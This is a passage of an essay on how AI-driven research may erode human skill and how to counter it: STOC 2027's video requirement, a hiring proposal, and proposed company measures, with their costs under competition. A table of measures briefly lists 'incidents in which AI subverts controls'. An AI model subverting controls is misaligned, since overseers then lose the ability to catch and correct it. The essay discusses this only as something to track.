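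STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further and changed some of its rules. It will require a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027. Its committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (STOC 2027 program committee, 2026, *STOC 2027*). Authors may still use AI. Each can submit at most five papers, and the submissions are public.

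Submissions have risen despite the rules, though they might have risen more without them. The public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two conferences. Nobody yet knows whether the videos improve understanding, and an author could read out a script that AI had written. Live questions would be a better test, but would take far more of reviewers' time. Watching all 1,665 videos, at twenty minutes each, would already take 555 hours.

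Hiring committees see few enough people to question each one at length. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from that month onwards, and would test how well the candidate understands them. This would reduce the reward for publishing many papers. Candidates could rehearse with AI, but one who rehearsed until they could answer an expert's unexpected questions would have learned the material. The main risk is that committees would favour people who talk well. The proposal is too new for anyone to have compared its results with those of ordinary hiring.

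### Reporting, and the cost of going slower

None of these remedies will last if companies can't tell whether people are losing skill. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose measures that companies could start to track. None is designed to test human skill, but several could give early warning that it is declining.

| Measure | Effort for the company | What it could indicate about people |
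|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | low | how much judgment people have handed over |
| How researchers spend their time | low | how much hands-on practice they still get |
| Incidents in which AI subverts controls | moderate | how often oversight has something serious to catch |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | high | which errors people missed |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | high | how well people do alone, if one group works without AI |

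The last two would be the most informative about skill but are among the hardest to carry out. A company that repeated the randomised comparison every year with similar tasks could see whether its staff were getting worse at working alone. Time records are easier to keep, but an hour logged as "review" could have been spent reading carefully or just clicking approve.

Reporting also has drawbacks. Time tracking can intrude on employees' privacy, and detailed figures could help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the measures confidentially and publish only industry totals. That would protect secrets, but it would also hide which companies were doing badly. OpenAI supports a legal requirement for companies to track publicly their progress towards recursive self-improvement. This would show the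 public how much AI is doing, but showing what people can still do would require an extra measure.

Competition discourages keeping people in the research itself much more than it discourages a monthly day of practice. Under the earlier assumptions, in which AI does its part 20 times faster, research runs 10.3 times as fast when people keep 5% of the work and 4.2 times as fast when they keep 20%. A company that kept 20% while its competitors kept 5% would quickly fall behind. The slower pace would also delay useful discoveries as well as dangerous ones.

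A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may have to consider minimum levels of human involvement. But a national rule wouldn't bind companies in other countries, and work could move there. When OpenAI restricted Astra, most of the computing power had gone to other models within a week. Companies could also meet a minimum on paper by having engineers approve changes they hadn't read, which would slow research without giving anyone much practice.
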